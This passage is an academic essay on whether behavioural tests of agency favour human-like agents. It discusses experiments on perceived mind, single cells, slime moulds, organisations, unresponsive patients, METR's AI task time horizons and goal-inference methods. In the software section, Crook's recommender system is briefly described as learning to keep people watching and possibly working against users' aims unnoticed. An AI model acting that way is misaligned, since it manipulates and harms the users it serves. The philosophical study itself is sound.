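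In the second study, students watched films of robots, toy figures and simple shapes moving at a human walking rhythm, much slower, or much faster. They rated how conscious, intelligent and thoughtful each thing seemed, and how intentional its behaviour was. In the third, they watched pedestrians who actually walked slowly, normally or fast along a street in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In both studies, whatever moved at a normal human walking pace got the highest ratings.

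In the last study, an animated purple blob oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle, always at the same speed. Only the speed of the people in the background varied. They moved at the blob's speed, at a third of it, or at more than three times it. Viewers attributed the most mind to the blob when the people moved at its speed.

| What people rated | Participants | Relation between speed and perceived mind |
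|---|---|---|
| 22 familiar animals, plants and objects | 240 | Correlation with distance from human speed of −0.44 to −0.63 in three samples |
| Robots, toys and shapes | 63 | η² = 0.15 |
| Pedestrians | 49 | η² = 0.26 over three films, 0.18 for the first film alone |
| The purple blob | 94 | η² = 0.04 |

Here η² is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that speed accounts for. The effect for the blob is small and right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, which weakens the best evidence that people use human speed as the standard. The blob never changed, so the result can't come from fast films being harder to follow or slow ones being dull.

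The experiment with pedestrians has a different problem, in that the students may have judged slow and fast walkers less capable without seeing less of a mind in them. No one doubts that a person walking along a pavement has a mind, and three of the four questions asked how competent, intelligent and smart the person looked. When Morewedge and colleagues dropped the fourth question, which asked whether the person appeared to have a mind, the result hardly changed.

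Preston, one of the original experimenters, later came to a similar view. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) reports two more studies of people walking at three speeds, in which average walkers again did best. This time the questions included unflattering mental traits. If average speed makes people see more mind, it should raise the ratings for bad traits as well as good ones. Instead, viewers gave average walkers more of the good traits and fewer of the bad, and how much they liked the person overall accounted for the pattern. The finding about walkers has held up, but it is probably a halo effect, in which a good general impression spreads to particular judgements. The follow-up did not include robots or blobs, so it neither confirms nor explains away those results.

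A halo effect is still unfair to people who move unusually, but the unfairness differs from the kind Wong describes, because someone can think poorly of a slow walker without doubting that she is walking on purpose.

### Movements that people misread

Psychologists have also used films of triangles to study autism. Autistic people tend to describe the triangles' supposed thoughts less aptly than other people, and researchers usually took this as a sign of trouble understanding minds. But a non-autistic graphic artist made the standard films. In *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) asked whether typical adults would do any better with films made by autistic people.

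They asked autistic and typical adults to steer two triangles across a table with magnets so as to depict coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising. Some months later, 24 typical and 22 autistic adults watched 48 of these animations, half made by each group, and rated from 1 to 50 how strongly each animation depicted each of the four words. The accuracy score was the rating for the intended word minus the average rating for the other three.

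Typical adults scored nearly three points higher on animations by typical people than on those by autistic people, a moderate effect (*d* = 0.66, where *d* measures a difference in standard deviations). Autistic adults did about equally well with both kinds (*d* = 0.14). The contrast between the two groups of observers was only just significant (*p* = 0.048). The autistic animators' movements had more jerk, meaning that their acceleration changed more abruptly (*d* = 0.79). All the animators had described their plans before moving the triangles, and other typical adults understood both groups' descriptions equally well, so typical observers' difficulty with the autistic animators' work seems to have come from the movement rather than the ideas behind it.

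Edey and colleagues think people interpret movement by drawing on their experience of their own movement. Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*. The animators were 51 people from the general population, and the observers were 37 others who also made their own animations. Observers were more accurate when an animation's jerk was close to the jerk in their own version, but the estimated effect of this similarity was smaller than that of the animation's own jerk (0.38 against 1.03 points of accuracy). Jerky animations of mocking, seducing and surprising were harder to read on average, an effect that doesn't depend on resemblance. This effect can't fully explain the earlier experiment, because the autistic observers there did not find the jerkier animations noticeably harder.

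A replication gave a mixed result. Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, registered their predictions in advance and tested 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic in each country. In Britain, non-autistic observers scored about 7 points lower on autistic people's animations of arguing, surprising and teasing than on non-autistic people's (each rating ran from 0 to 100), but the uncertainty was large enough to include no difference. Adding animations of following, searching and dancing to the analysis gave an estimated gap of 8.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 15.6. In Japan the estimated difference was close to zero, at 0.2 points in the other direction, and similarity of jerk made no difference to accuracy either. Schuster and colleagues had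 expected movement similarity to matter less in Japan, because people there may rely less on body movements to show what they feel, but the disappearance of the gap between autistic and non-autistic animators was unexpected.

The original finding holds up reasonably well in Britain, but it may not be true of people in general. It also concerns reading people correctly, which is different from recognising that they are acting. Someone who knows no Finnish can still tell that a Finn is speaking. The observers in these experiments rated how well each word fitted an animation, and nobody asked them whether the triangles were doing anything on purpose. Someone who thought the triangles were only drifting could have given every word the lowest rating, but the accuracy score would not distinguish her from someone who found all the words equally fitting. A typical adult who took an autistic person's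 coaxing for mocking misread what the person meant, but she still saw something purposeful.

Testing recognition would not be difficult. The standard task already includes films in which the triangles move at random. An experimenter could mix those with animations by both groups and ask viewers which ones someone had intended to mean something. If viewers judged more of the autistic people's animations to be random than the other group's, that would be direct evidence for Wong's charge, because every animator was an agent.

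There is some reason to expect a link, because observers recognise agents partly by their apparent goals. If they can't work out the goal of a movement, it may look random, and people seldom treat a randomly moving object as an agent. Edey and colleagues worry about a similar mistake in autism diagnosis, which clinicians base partly on how people behave. A clinician who can't read a patient's expressions may conclude that the patient lacks social understanding.

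### Apes and monkeys as observers

Experiments with human observers leave it unclear whether people favour things that resemble themselves or things that resemble animals in general. Rapport Munro and colleagues instead tested six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo, which used a touchscreen to walk through a virtual arena and catch a pig or a boar for a reward of fruit. In the test trials, a competitor always got the prey first. The competitor was a monkey or a geometric shape. One monkey and one shape moved towards the prey, while the other monkey and the other shape stood beside it until it fell over. Each chimpanzee had 240 of these trials and another 240 in which the competitor left the prey alone.

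The experimenters counted the trials in which a chimpanzee directed an emotional reaction at the competitor. Most often this meant banging on its image, but some chimpanzees also spat, vocalised or jumped up and down. The chimpanzees reacted significantly more often to monkeys than to shapes (*p* = 0.004). Whether the competitor moved made no significant difference, but the result was close to significance (*p* = 0.06), and movement did matter for two of the six animals. With so few animals, the experiment doesn't rule out some effect of self-propulsion.

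Frustration at losing doesn't seem to explain the chimpanzees' reactions to the monkeys on its own, because they lost just as surely to the cube and the pyramid. In trials that they could win, they also reacted to the monkeys 24 times and to the shapes only twice. Sometimes they went up to a monkey and banged on it before they collected the prey.

The chimpanzees' reactions are harder to interpret. The moving monkeys walked while the moving shapes slid, and even the stationary monkeys bobbed their heads a little. The moving shapes also followed fixed, straight paths, without going around obstacles or adjusting to anyone, so they gave few of the signs that lead people to see a plain box as an agent. Chimpanzees might react differently to a pyramid that dodged them. They also banged on the stationary monkeys, so their reactions may show more about what they think an animal looks like than about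 what they think it can do.

The chimpanzees may have preferred the monkey to the cube because it looks more like them. But the same six chimpanzees had behaved in much the same way towards virtual elephants and gorillas in an earlier experiment, although it included no shapes for comparison. An animal's body may be enough to prompt this behaviour, whether or not it looks like theirs.

Earlier evidence also suggests that appearance matters to chimpanzees. Kano and Call showed them videos in which a human hand or a mechanical claw grasped one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, the chimpanzees' eye movements showed that they expected the hand, but not the claw, to reach for the same object again. However, zoo chimpanzees see a lot of human hands, and the claw's arm extended out of the picture, much like the rod in the experiment with infants.

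People see a story in animations like Heider and Simmel's, but rhesus monkeys may not see anything like one. Schafroth, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes*, measured how long monkeys looked at such animations. People look longest at scenes in which the shapes seem to respond to each other's thoughts, but the monkeys' viewing patterns gave no sign that they attributed thoughts to the shapes. Earlier research suggests that monkeys do attribute simple goals to other monkeys, so they can recognize at least some agents.

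### Bacteria as judges

In 2006 Cronin and colleagues proposed an even less human observer, the natural cell. Biologists build synthetic cells, which are tiny artificial compartments containing some of the machinery of a living cell, but they have no agreed definition of life to judge them by. In the chemical imitation game that Cronin and colleagues suggested, researchers would test whether natural cells can communicate with a synthetic cell as they would with one another. The game tests for life, not agency, but it shows what happens when a test uses no human standard.

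Lentini and colleagues later tried something like it with the bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*. Damiano and Stano (2020), in *On the "Life-Likeness" of Synthetic Cells*, explain how the scoring worked. The bacteria sent a chemical signal to synthetic cells, and the researchers compared the activity of the bacteria's genes with what happens when the bacteria communicate among themselves. When the synthetic cells could not reply, 175 genes behaved differently. When they could, only 107 did. Replying had removed 68 of the 175 differences, which gives a score of

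(175 − 107) / 175 ≈ 39 per cent.

Damiano and Stano find the figure of 39 per cent hard to believe. The synthetic cell made only two proteins itself, using about a hundred ready-made components that the experimenters had put inside it. Damiano and Stano imagine a simpler cell that makes one of the two proteins, and a far more complex one that makes all the components too. If all three sent the same reply, the bacteria would respond in the same way and all three would score 39 per cent. The experimenters had themselves suggested that the figure really suited a hypothetical cell able to make its own machinery. Damiano and Stano would rather compare a synthetic cell's internal organisation with that of a system that produces and maintains itself, and they guess that the cell in the experiment would then score under 1 per cent. They acknowledge the objection that this brings back the problem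 of defining life, which Turing's method was supposed to avoid.

The bacterial judge is also biased. Replacing human judges with bacteria removes human prejudices, but a bacterium's standard is, if anything, narrower, because it responds to particular molecules. A living yeast cell that does not make them would score nothing, like the program without the password in the proof by Mitropolsky and colleagues. A much simpler system can get a response if it happens to have the right chemistry. In 2009 Gardner and colleagues ran a sugar-forming reaction inside fatty bubbles, and some of its products escaped, reacted with borate in the surrounding liquid and triggered a response in a related bacterium.

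### Bias or noise

An investigator can reduce random errors by recruiting more observers. Averaging over a hundred people makes independent random errors about ten times smaller, but it doesn't reduce errors that everyone makes in the same direction.

Some of the errors in these experiments run in the same direction, which makes them more than noise. Observers favored average walkers in every study that compared walking speeds, and non-autistic British adults had more trouble with autistic people's movements in two separate samples. It is much less certain that resemblance to the observer causes these errors. The speed studies did not compare fast-walking observers with slow-walking ones, so people may prefer the speed that is normal around them rather than the speed closest to their own. The experiments on jerk did measure resemblance to the individual observer, but they found a small effect,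 which did not appear in Japan.

An unusual agent is at a disadvantage under either explanation, but the remedies differ. An investigator should look for judges who resemble the candidate if observers favour agents like themselves, whereas experience with the candidate might be enough if they favour what is familiar. Edey and colleagues suggest that autistic observers may have read both kinds of animation equally well because they have lifelong experience of both typical people's movements and their own. They propose testing whether typical adults who know many autistic people also get better at reading autistic people's movements.

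Neither remedy is available for a candidate that is the first of its kind. Observers must then rely on more general cues, such as whether it goes round obstacles and responds to what others do. People take these cues as signs of agency even in a featureless box, so a judge who is asked whether something is acting, rather than whether it is human, isn't necessarily looking for something like herself. She might still miss behaviour that is very slow, such as a detour that takes a month.

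## Cases of agents that do not behave like the paradigm

To support Wong's charge, critics still need an example of an agent that fails the test, and a reason to call it an agent that doesn't rest on its likeness to agents we already recognise. The people whom interrogators mistook for machines talk much as other people do, but Wong is worried about agents that behave quite differently.

Good examples are scarce because candidates that behave less like people are more certain to fail the test but less widely accepted as agents. A sceptic can answer most examples by saying that the candidate is not an agent and that the test classified it correctly.

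### Single cells

*E. coli* finds food by chemotaxis, which means moving in response to chemicals. Receptor proteins in its outer layer bind food molecules. When they bind few, they keep an enzyme called CheA active, which attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate attached then reaches the motors that turn the cell's flagella, the long filaments it swims with, and makes them more likely to reverse. While the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward for about a second. When some motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, leaving it pointing in a roughly random direction.

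If the cell is swimming toward more food, its receptors bind more of it, CheA becomes less active, and the next tumble comes later. A slower reaction then adds methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity at the new level of food. Because of this delay, the cell responds to whether food has increased over the last few seconds, and hardly at all to how much there is. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, point out that the bacterium has no information about its own position. It registers only the rise and fall of one quantity, even though an observer sees it travel up a gradient.

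Two accounts of agency give grounds for counting single cells as agents without comparing them to people. Tyler Burge looks for "coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from its central capacities and not purely from its subsystems. His example is a paramecium, a single-celled organism that turns its whole body to bring its mouth to food. He contrasts this with the transfer of proteins through its membranes, which involves no unified behaviour.

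Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, argues that this criterion fails. Burge wants to separate actions from behaviour that belongs to the whole organism but is passive, such as shivering or sneezing. In large animals he can roughly identify actions with what the central nervous system controls. The nearest equivalent in a paramecium is the nucleus, but the nucleus regulates nearly everything the cell does, so all its behaviour would count as action. Pollon concedes that Burge offered a guide, not a definition, but thinks a guide compatible with any biological finding is trivial. The guide is also little help with *E. coli*, which has no nucleus, though Burge's own examples are paramecia and amoebae, and he appears to have wanted to leave bacteria out.

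Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency includes agents that do not behave like the paradigm. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to norms set by what it needs to keep going. This gives three conditions. The first is individuality, which means that an agent must mark itself off from its environment, as a cell does by continually rebuilding itself and its membrane. The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the agent must be a source of its interaction with the environment. The third is normativity, which means that the interaction must be able to go well or badly for the agent itself, by a standard that comes from its own organisation.

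They express the asymmetry with a small model. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment, and *Q* the conditions that govern how they affect each other. Then

*dS/dt* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*) and *dE/dt* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*).

So far the two sides are on a par. What makes the system the active one is that at certain times it can change some of the conditions, *p*, within *Q*:

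Δ*p* = *H*(*S*).

Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it obey the same physics on the way down. They differ in the moment before, when the diver's muscles changed the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air. The same explanation applies to a gliding bird, which relies almost entirely on the wind and makes only small adjustments.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to several cases. A gas in a container fails all three. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis fails because it isn't the source of the process. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails for the same reason, although the warmth is good for it. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person herself but follows no norm of hers. A bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism meets all three conditions.

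In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims toward chemicals it can't use as food, and that mutants unable to digest a sugar still swim toward it. The swimming in the textbook case therefore depends on the cell's receptors, whether or not the cell can metabolise what they detect. A defender can reply that agents make mistakes, and that people drink diet lemonade even though it gives them almost no energy. But a norm that comes from self-maintenance governs this behaviour less closely than the definition suggests, and a sceptic will say that evolution gave the cell a mechanism that usually works.

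Pollon's own proposal relies on what organisms do and leaves open whether they represent anything. On this view, an organism acts when it moves toward the best place overall, given several, often competing, features of its surroundings. Pollon argues that the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia* both do this. Fulda likewise bases bacterial agency on a capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for behaviour that an environment offers, without requiring cognition. Neither account depends on whether the organism could pass for a person. Still, Pollon thinks the best sign of a good theory is that it shows how human agency is continuous with that of other organisms, so humans remain the reference point at one end of the continuum.

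A bacterium would fail a comparison with a person, because it can neither converse nor move like one. It could pass a comparison with another cell, but so could a dot on a screen that turns at random, and less often while some number is rising. To a sceptic, calling the cell an agent seems to add nothing if chemistry explains every turn and a dot can reproduce the pattern. It is hard to base the charge of bias on this case, because theories built to recognise simple agents differ on whether a bacterium is one.

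### Plants and slime moulds

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei and no neurons. It spreads over a surface as a network of tubes and leaves a trail of slime. In 2012 Chris Reid, Tanya Latty and colleagues reported an experiment on this trail in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*. They put slime moulds in front of a U-shaped barrier with sugar behind it. Anything that simply heads for the sugar gets stuck in the bend of the U. Roboticists use the same kind of trap to defeat simple robots.

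On clean agar jelly, 23 of 24 slime moulds got round a barrier and reached sugar within five days. On agar that the experimenters had already coated with slime, only 8 of 24 did. A slime mould normally avoids its own trail, which keeps it from searching the same place again, but with slime everywhere it could not use the trail to tell where it had been. The comparison is a good one because the barrier, the sugar and the organism were the same in both conditions.

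Going round an obstacle is one of the cues people use to recognise agents, even in a featureless box. But an observer watching the slime mould in real time would see almost nothing, and people see less mind in things that move much more slowly than they do. A speeded-up film would help with this. It wouldn't help if the test was for being a person, because the slime mould can't hold a conversation any more than the bacterium can.

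Plants are harder to classify. According to Pollon, Burge holds that plants do not exhibit behaviour, which is not how biologists generally use the word. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a living system is an agent if it must regulate its interactions to stay alive, and a seedling that grows toward light would presumably qualify. Their definition doesn't require movement from place to place. Militello (2019), in *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, applies the same three conditions to bacteria that live inside other organisms and have lost the ability to swim. *Buchnera*, which lives in pea aphids, still has genes for parts of a flagellum but probably uses them to move proteins. Militello thinks such bacteria have had their agency restricted but have not necessarily lost all of it, and a test of movement would miss any that remains.

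The usual objection is that talk of agency in such organisms is only a useful way of speaking. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, divide this objection into two questions: whether explanations that appeal to agency describe something real, and whether biologists could replace them with explanations that don't. Replacement looks easy for the slime mould, which moves toward sugar and away from slime. A robot following those two rules would presumably escape the trap too.

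DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, criticise the wider idea that all organisms show goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that this idea is theoretically unsound and that current biology does not support it. James DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally applied to human behaviour, and that extending it to all of biology risks ascribing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that it is a bold claim to say mechanism and selection cannot explain agency, and that it needs strong proof, but complains that DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen a broad target.

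Ball has a point in this debate. Someone can call a slime mould an agent while accepting that chemistry explains how it moves, just as we call a person an agent while accepting that nerves and muscles explain how they move. DiFrisco's worry about self-awareness also has less force against Barandiaran and colleagues, whose conditions do not mention awareness. But whoever accuses the test of bias has to show that the slime mould really is an agent. If "agent" is only a convenient description of it, the test has not excluded a real agent, and the barrier experiment can't tell us whether the description is more than convenient.

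### Groups

Militello also describes *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism that lives in the gut of termites. It has four flagella, but bacteria attached to its surface propel it. When researchers suppressed the bacteria with antibiotics or starvation, it could no longer move. It looks like one swimmer under a microscope, but the many bacteria that move it are separate organisms with their own genomes. A movement test would classify the swimmer as an agent or a non-agent without showing which organisms produced the movement.

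Companies and committees raise the same difficulty. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right. They define an agent, roughly, as something that represents how things are, has aims, and acts on both together. They also argue that the views a company announces and the policies it pursues often cannot simply be those of most of its members.

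Suppose a charity's board will open a clinic only if there is a need for it, enough money and enough staff. The board's three members disagree.

| | Need? | Money? | Staff? | Open the clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent, because the board would affirm all three conditions but refuse to open the clinic, which follows from them. The board can avoid this by voting only on the three conditions and accepting what follows. It then decides to open the clinic, although every member thinks it shouldn't.

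In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem in this example is general. For connected questions like these, no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent opinions the members may have, gives the members equal weight, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. To act coherently over time, a group therefore has to let some of its judgements differ from its members' judgements on the same questions. List and Pettit conclude that such a group can have attitudes of its own, though they do not suggest that it has a mind over and above its members and the way they are organised.

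The sceptic replies that three people voted under a rule and then somebody signed the lease. On this view, only human beings acted, and "the board decided" is shorthand for what they did. The reply has some force, but it doesn't explain why the lease was signed. No member wanted the clinic, so what each of them wanted can't fully explain the decision. Adding the rule completes the explanation, but the rule and the votes together are more or less what List and Pettit mean by the group.

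An organisation does not speak or move like an individual agent. If the charity's press officer types its answers in the imitation game, it will probably pass, but only because the press officer is a person. If the board debates and votes on every reply, the answers will take weeks and read like the minutes of a meeting. The charity has no movements of its own to compare, because people drive the vans and cranes that do its work. So the test can fail a group or pass one of its employees, but it cannot assess the group through the employee. For anyone who accepts List and Pettit's argument, the test excludes a real agent. Many people do not accept it, and the fact that courts hold companies responsible will not persuade them, since the law can treat things as persons for convenience.

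### Patients who cannot respond

In the cases so far, a sceptic can deny that the candidate is an agent. This is much harder when the candidate is a human following instructions.

After some severe brain injuries, people open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Doctors have called this condition the vegetative state. *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), by Adrian Owen and colleagues, describes a 23-year-old woman who had been in this condition for five months after a road accident. The researchers put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through the rooms of her home at others. She was given thirty seconds to imagine each scene before they told her to rest.

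When she was told to imagine playing tennis, the scans showed activity in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in planning movement. When she was told to imagine moving around her home, they showed activity in regions that people use to find their way around. The researchers could not distinguish her responses from those of healthy volunteers. They argued that she had decided to cooperate and that this was an intentional act.

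Critics objected that the word "tennis" might have set off the patient's brain activity automatically. Owen and colleagues answered that the response to hearing a word is brief, whereas hers lasted until they told her to rest. In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues tested 54 patients and found five who could change their brain activity on request. One man answered yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and his home for the other, and got five out of six right, which is hard to explain as a reflex.

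The largest study so far shows that such patients are not rare. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Yelena Bodien and colleagues examined 353 people at six centres with brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, or both. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to spoken commands, 60 (25 per cent) nevertheless followed instructions, according to their scans or recordings.

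The method also misses people. Another 112 patients did respond visibly to commands, but only 43 of them, or 38 per cent, showed a response in the recordings. Imagining something for half a minute, over and over, takes more concentration than looking where a doctor points. If the recordings were no more sensitive in the patients without visible responses, and if none of the sixty was a false alarm, the true number able to follow instructions would be about

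60 / (43/112) ≈ 156,

or 65 per cent of the 241. Both assumptions are doubtful, so this is no more than an indication that 25 per cent may be too low.

These patients fail every test of conversation or movement. They type nothing, and an observer at the bedside sees only stillness or reflexes. The observer might even make two mistakes, taking a reflex for an action and missing the imagining, which is what the patient is really doing. Yet these patients belong to the kind of agent that everybody takes as the paradigm. Most were healthy adults until their injury, and nobody needs a theory of minimal agency to accept that a person who imagines tennis when asked, and stops when told to, is doing something. Only someone who denied that mental actions exist could disagree, and that person could not use Turing's test for agency either, because the step from thinking to acting depends on mental actions.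 The patients are therefore the clearest case against a test that relies on outward behaviour, since they are a familiar kind of agent and that behaviour is missing altogether.

A defender can object that Monti's patient never really took the test. He could communicate only very slowly, and with a better means of communicating he might have held a conversation that no interrogator could tell from anybody else's. On this view the injury is an auxiliary factor, in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, like having your hands tied during a written exam. That seems right. The case proves that agents can fail the test because they can't produce any output, and that a doctor who treats silence as evidence that agency is absent will sometimes be terribly wrong, but it doesn't show that there are agents whose natural way of behaving is unlike ours.

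Owen and colleagues' test also depends on resemblance. They knew what to look for because they had scanned healthy volunteers doing the same tasks. A patient whose injury had moved the functions used in those tasks to other parts of the brain might not show the same activity, and researchers would have no volunteers to scan for comparison if the unresponsive agent were of an unfamiliar kind.

### Software judged by the length of its tasks

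Developers of AI systems increasingly ask what a system can get done rather than whether it seems human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in programming and related fields, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The models run as software agents, meaning that a program lets them issue commands, see the results and continue.

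In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR warns that it can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its present tasks, so that figure mainly shows that the model had reached the limit of the test. The horizon refers to tasks of this sort, with results that a computer can usually check. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works unattended for 16 hours or can do whatever a person could do in two working days.

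The scale here is based on people, but the system does not have to work as they do. It can succeed even if it finishes in five minutes or uses a method no programmer would choose. In that respect, the measure avoids the bias Wong describes.

The length of the tasks a model can complete, in human time, measures how much work it saves us, but doesn't settle whether it is an agent. A computer can multiply in a second what would take a clerk a year, and nobody calls it an agent for that. A dog can complete none of METR's tasks, though it is an agent. METR's tasks do require more than multiplication, because a model usually has to try something, notice that it has failed and try something else. Choosing and revising are among the capacities that Chai and Railton list, so long horizons are some evidence of agency on their account. The score still doesn't show whether the model's behaviour is best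 explained by its having a goal.

Under the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), even a perfect score on the test would do little to show that a system is an agent. They complain that people call a robot an agent just because its parts hold together and somebody finds its performance useful. A coding system does not produce or maintain itself, and nothing goes badly for it when the program it wrote fails to run. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still derives agency from self-sustaining organisation, starting with protocells, simple forerunners of living cells. The 2009 definition allows for non-living agents, but they would need a comparable organisation.

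Many software agents would also fail the tests of resemblance. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without a persona, and a system set up to write code is even less likely to chat like a student. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook considers a recommender system, which neither chats nor moves but picks the next video for each viewer and learns to keep people watching. Crook rates it on eight dimensions drawn from several disciplines. It does well on pursuing a goal and coordinating its parts, fairly well on learning, and badly on having a body and reflecting on its goals. It also never starts anything until a user turns up.

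Crook notes that such a system gives few of the cues people use to recognise agents, so its users may not notice that it works against their aims. This is close to the system Wong fears, which has some of the substance of agency but almost none of the appearance. But the ratings are rough estimates, and Crook deliberately leaves aside whether the concept of agency applies to such systems. A sceptic can accept the whole profile and still call the recommender a very effective tool rather than an agent.

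The table compares the cases as evidence that the test excludes real agents.

| Case | Independent grounds for agency | Likely result in conversation and movement | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Meets the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues; Burge appears to exclude it | Fails both against a human; could pass against another cell, but so could a simulated dot | Weak to moderate, since theories of simple agency disagree about it |
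| Plants and slime moulds | Self-maintenance; the slime mould's use of its trail to escape a trap | Fail both; any cues are too slow to see without speeded-up film | Weak to moderate, since "agent" may be only a useful description |
| Organisation | Judgements that can differ from those of every member | Passes in conversation only through a human employee; has no movement of its own to compare | Moderate, for those who accept List and Pettit's argument |
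| Unresponsive patient who follows instructions | Sustained brain activity on request; in one patient, correct answers to questions | Fails both, for lack of any voluntary output | Strong against relying on outward behaviour; weaker as an example of an unfamiliar way of acting |
| Software agent | Long tasks completed, with errors noticed and corrected | Often fails in conversation without a persona; has no body to move | Unsettled, since success at tasks does not establish agency |

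## Tests that ask whether goals explain the behaviour

An investigator can test for goals directly, rather than count completed tasks as METR does. She checks whether she predicts a system's behaviour better when she supposes that it wants something. A system can pass without talking or moving like anything she knows. Wong presents this approach as one way to address his worry about bias, since a strange agent could pursue a goal in a way that no recognised agent would.

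### Three ways to predict a thermostat

The approach comes from Dennett, who distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. Wong illustrates the first two with a thermostat. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the state of the parts to predict that a circuit will close at a certain temperature. From the design stance, she can ignore the wiring and predict that the heating will come on when the room gets cold, because she knows that the thermostat is there to regulate the room's temperature. The design stance also works for organs, because evolution has given them functions.

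Someone who takes the intentional stance expects a system to do what would be rational given the beliefs and desires she ascribes to it. We take this stance when we see a mouse run from a cat and suppose that the mouse has seen the cat and is afraid. In another of Wong's examples, anyone who knows that Krisztina likes Handel can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera puts on his *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her nerves and muscles.

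Dennett thought the stance was more than a convenience. He imagined a Martian scientist who could calculate everything from physics alone, including each movement that takes Krisztina to the box office. The Martian would not see what those movements have in common with the quite different ones she would make to book by telephone. Dennett called such regularities "real patterns", because recognising them allows shorter and more general predictions than physics does. On his view, whether something is an intentional system depends only on whether the intentional stance is an appropriate way to make sense of it.

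The thermostat is a borderline case. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains that "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions, so neither the mechanical account nor the goal has a clear advantage. A falling stone is easier to classify. Someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict without mentioning a goal. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short and predicts much of its play.

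### Moving the light

Suppose that something unfamiliar makes nine out of ten moves towards a light on its right. The investigator considers two explanations. If it seeks light, each move is towards the light with probability 0.9. If it drifts right, each move is to the right with probability 0.9. Both explanations assign the sequence she saw the same probability,

0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039,

and they will go on agreeing for as long as the light stays where it is.

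So she moves the light to the left, and the thing makes nine of its next ten moves to the left. "Seeks light" again assigns this a probability of about 0.039. "Drifts right" now assigns it 0.1⁹ × 0.9, less than one in a billion. The new observations favour "seeks light" by about 43 million to one.

She did not need a reference agent to reach this result. The thing she tests could be an unknown kind of machine, or a slime mould that takes a week to make each move. It only has to make moves she can count and respond to a light she can shift.

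But she has shown only that the thing moves towards light rather than drifting. A simple rule, "turn towards the brighter side", predicts the same twenty moves as the goal of reaching the light. She could try to tell the two explanations apart by putting the light behind a barrier, like the one the slime moulds got round, where a thing following the simple rule would get stuck. But a more complicated rule could also produce a detour, so she needs a general way to compare goals with rules.

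### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues worked out such a comparison. They call anything that is not an agent a device. To describe a device, they state what it does in response to each input. To describe an agent, they state a goal and calculate which actions would best achieve it. They then average the predictions of many devices on one side and many agents on the other. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that these two averages assign to the observed behaviour, and both sides start out equally likely, then Bayes' theorem gives

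P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was directly in front of it and the direction of its last move, which still allowed well over a hundred trillion different rules. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and usually took a best step towards it, but sometimes made a random mistake.

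The calculation strongly favoured a device when the triangle ran in circles and when it followed the walls, although in the second case an onlooker might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, and the odds were higher still, at about 98,000 to one. That balloon was hard to reach, so a triangle without a goal would have been unlikely to get there even by a clumsy route.

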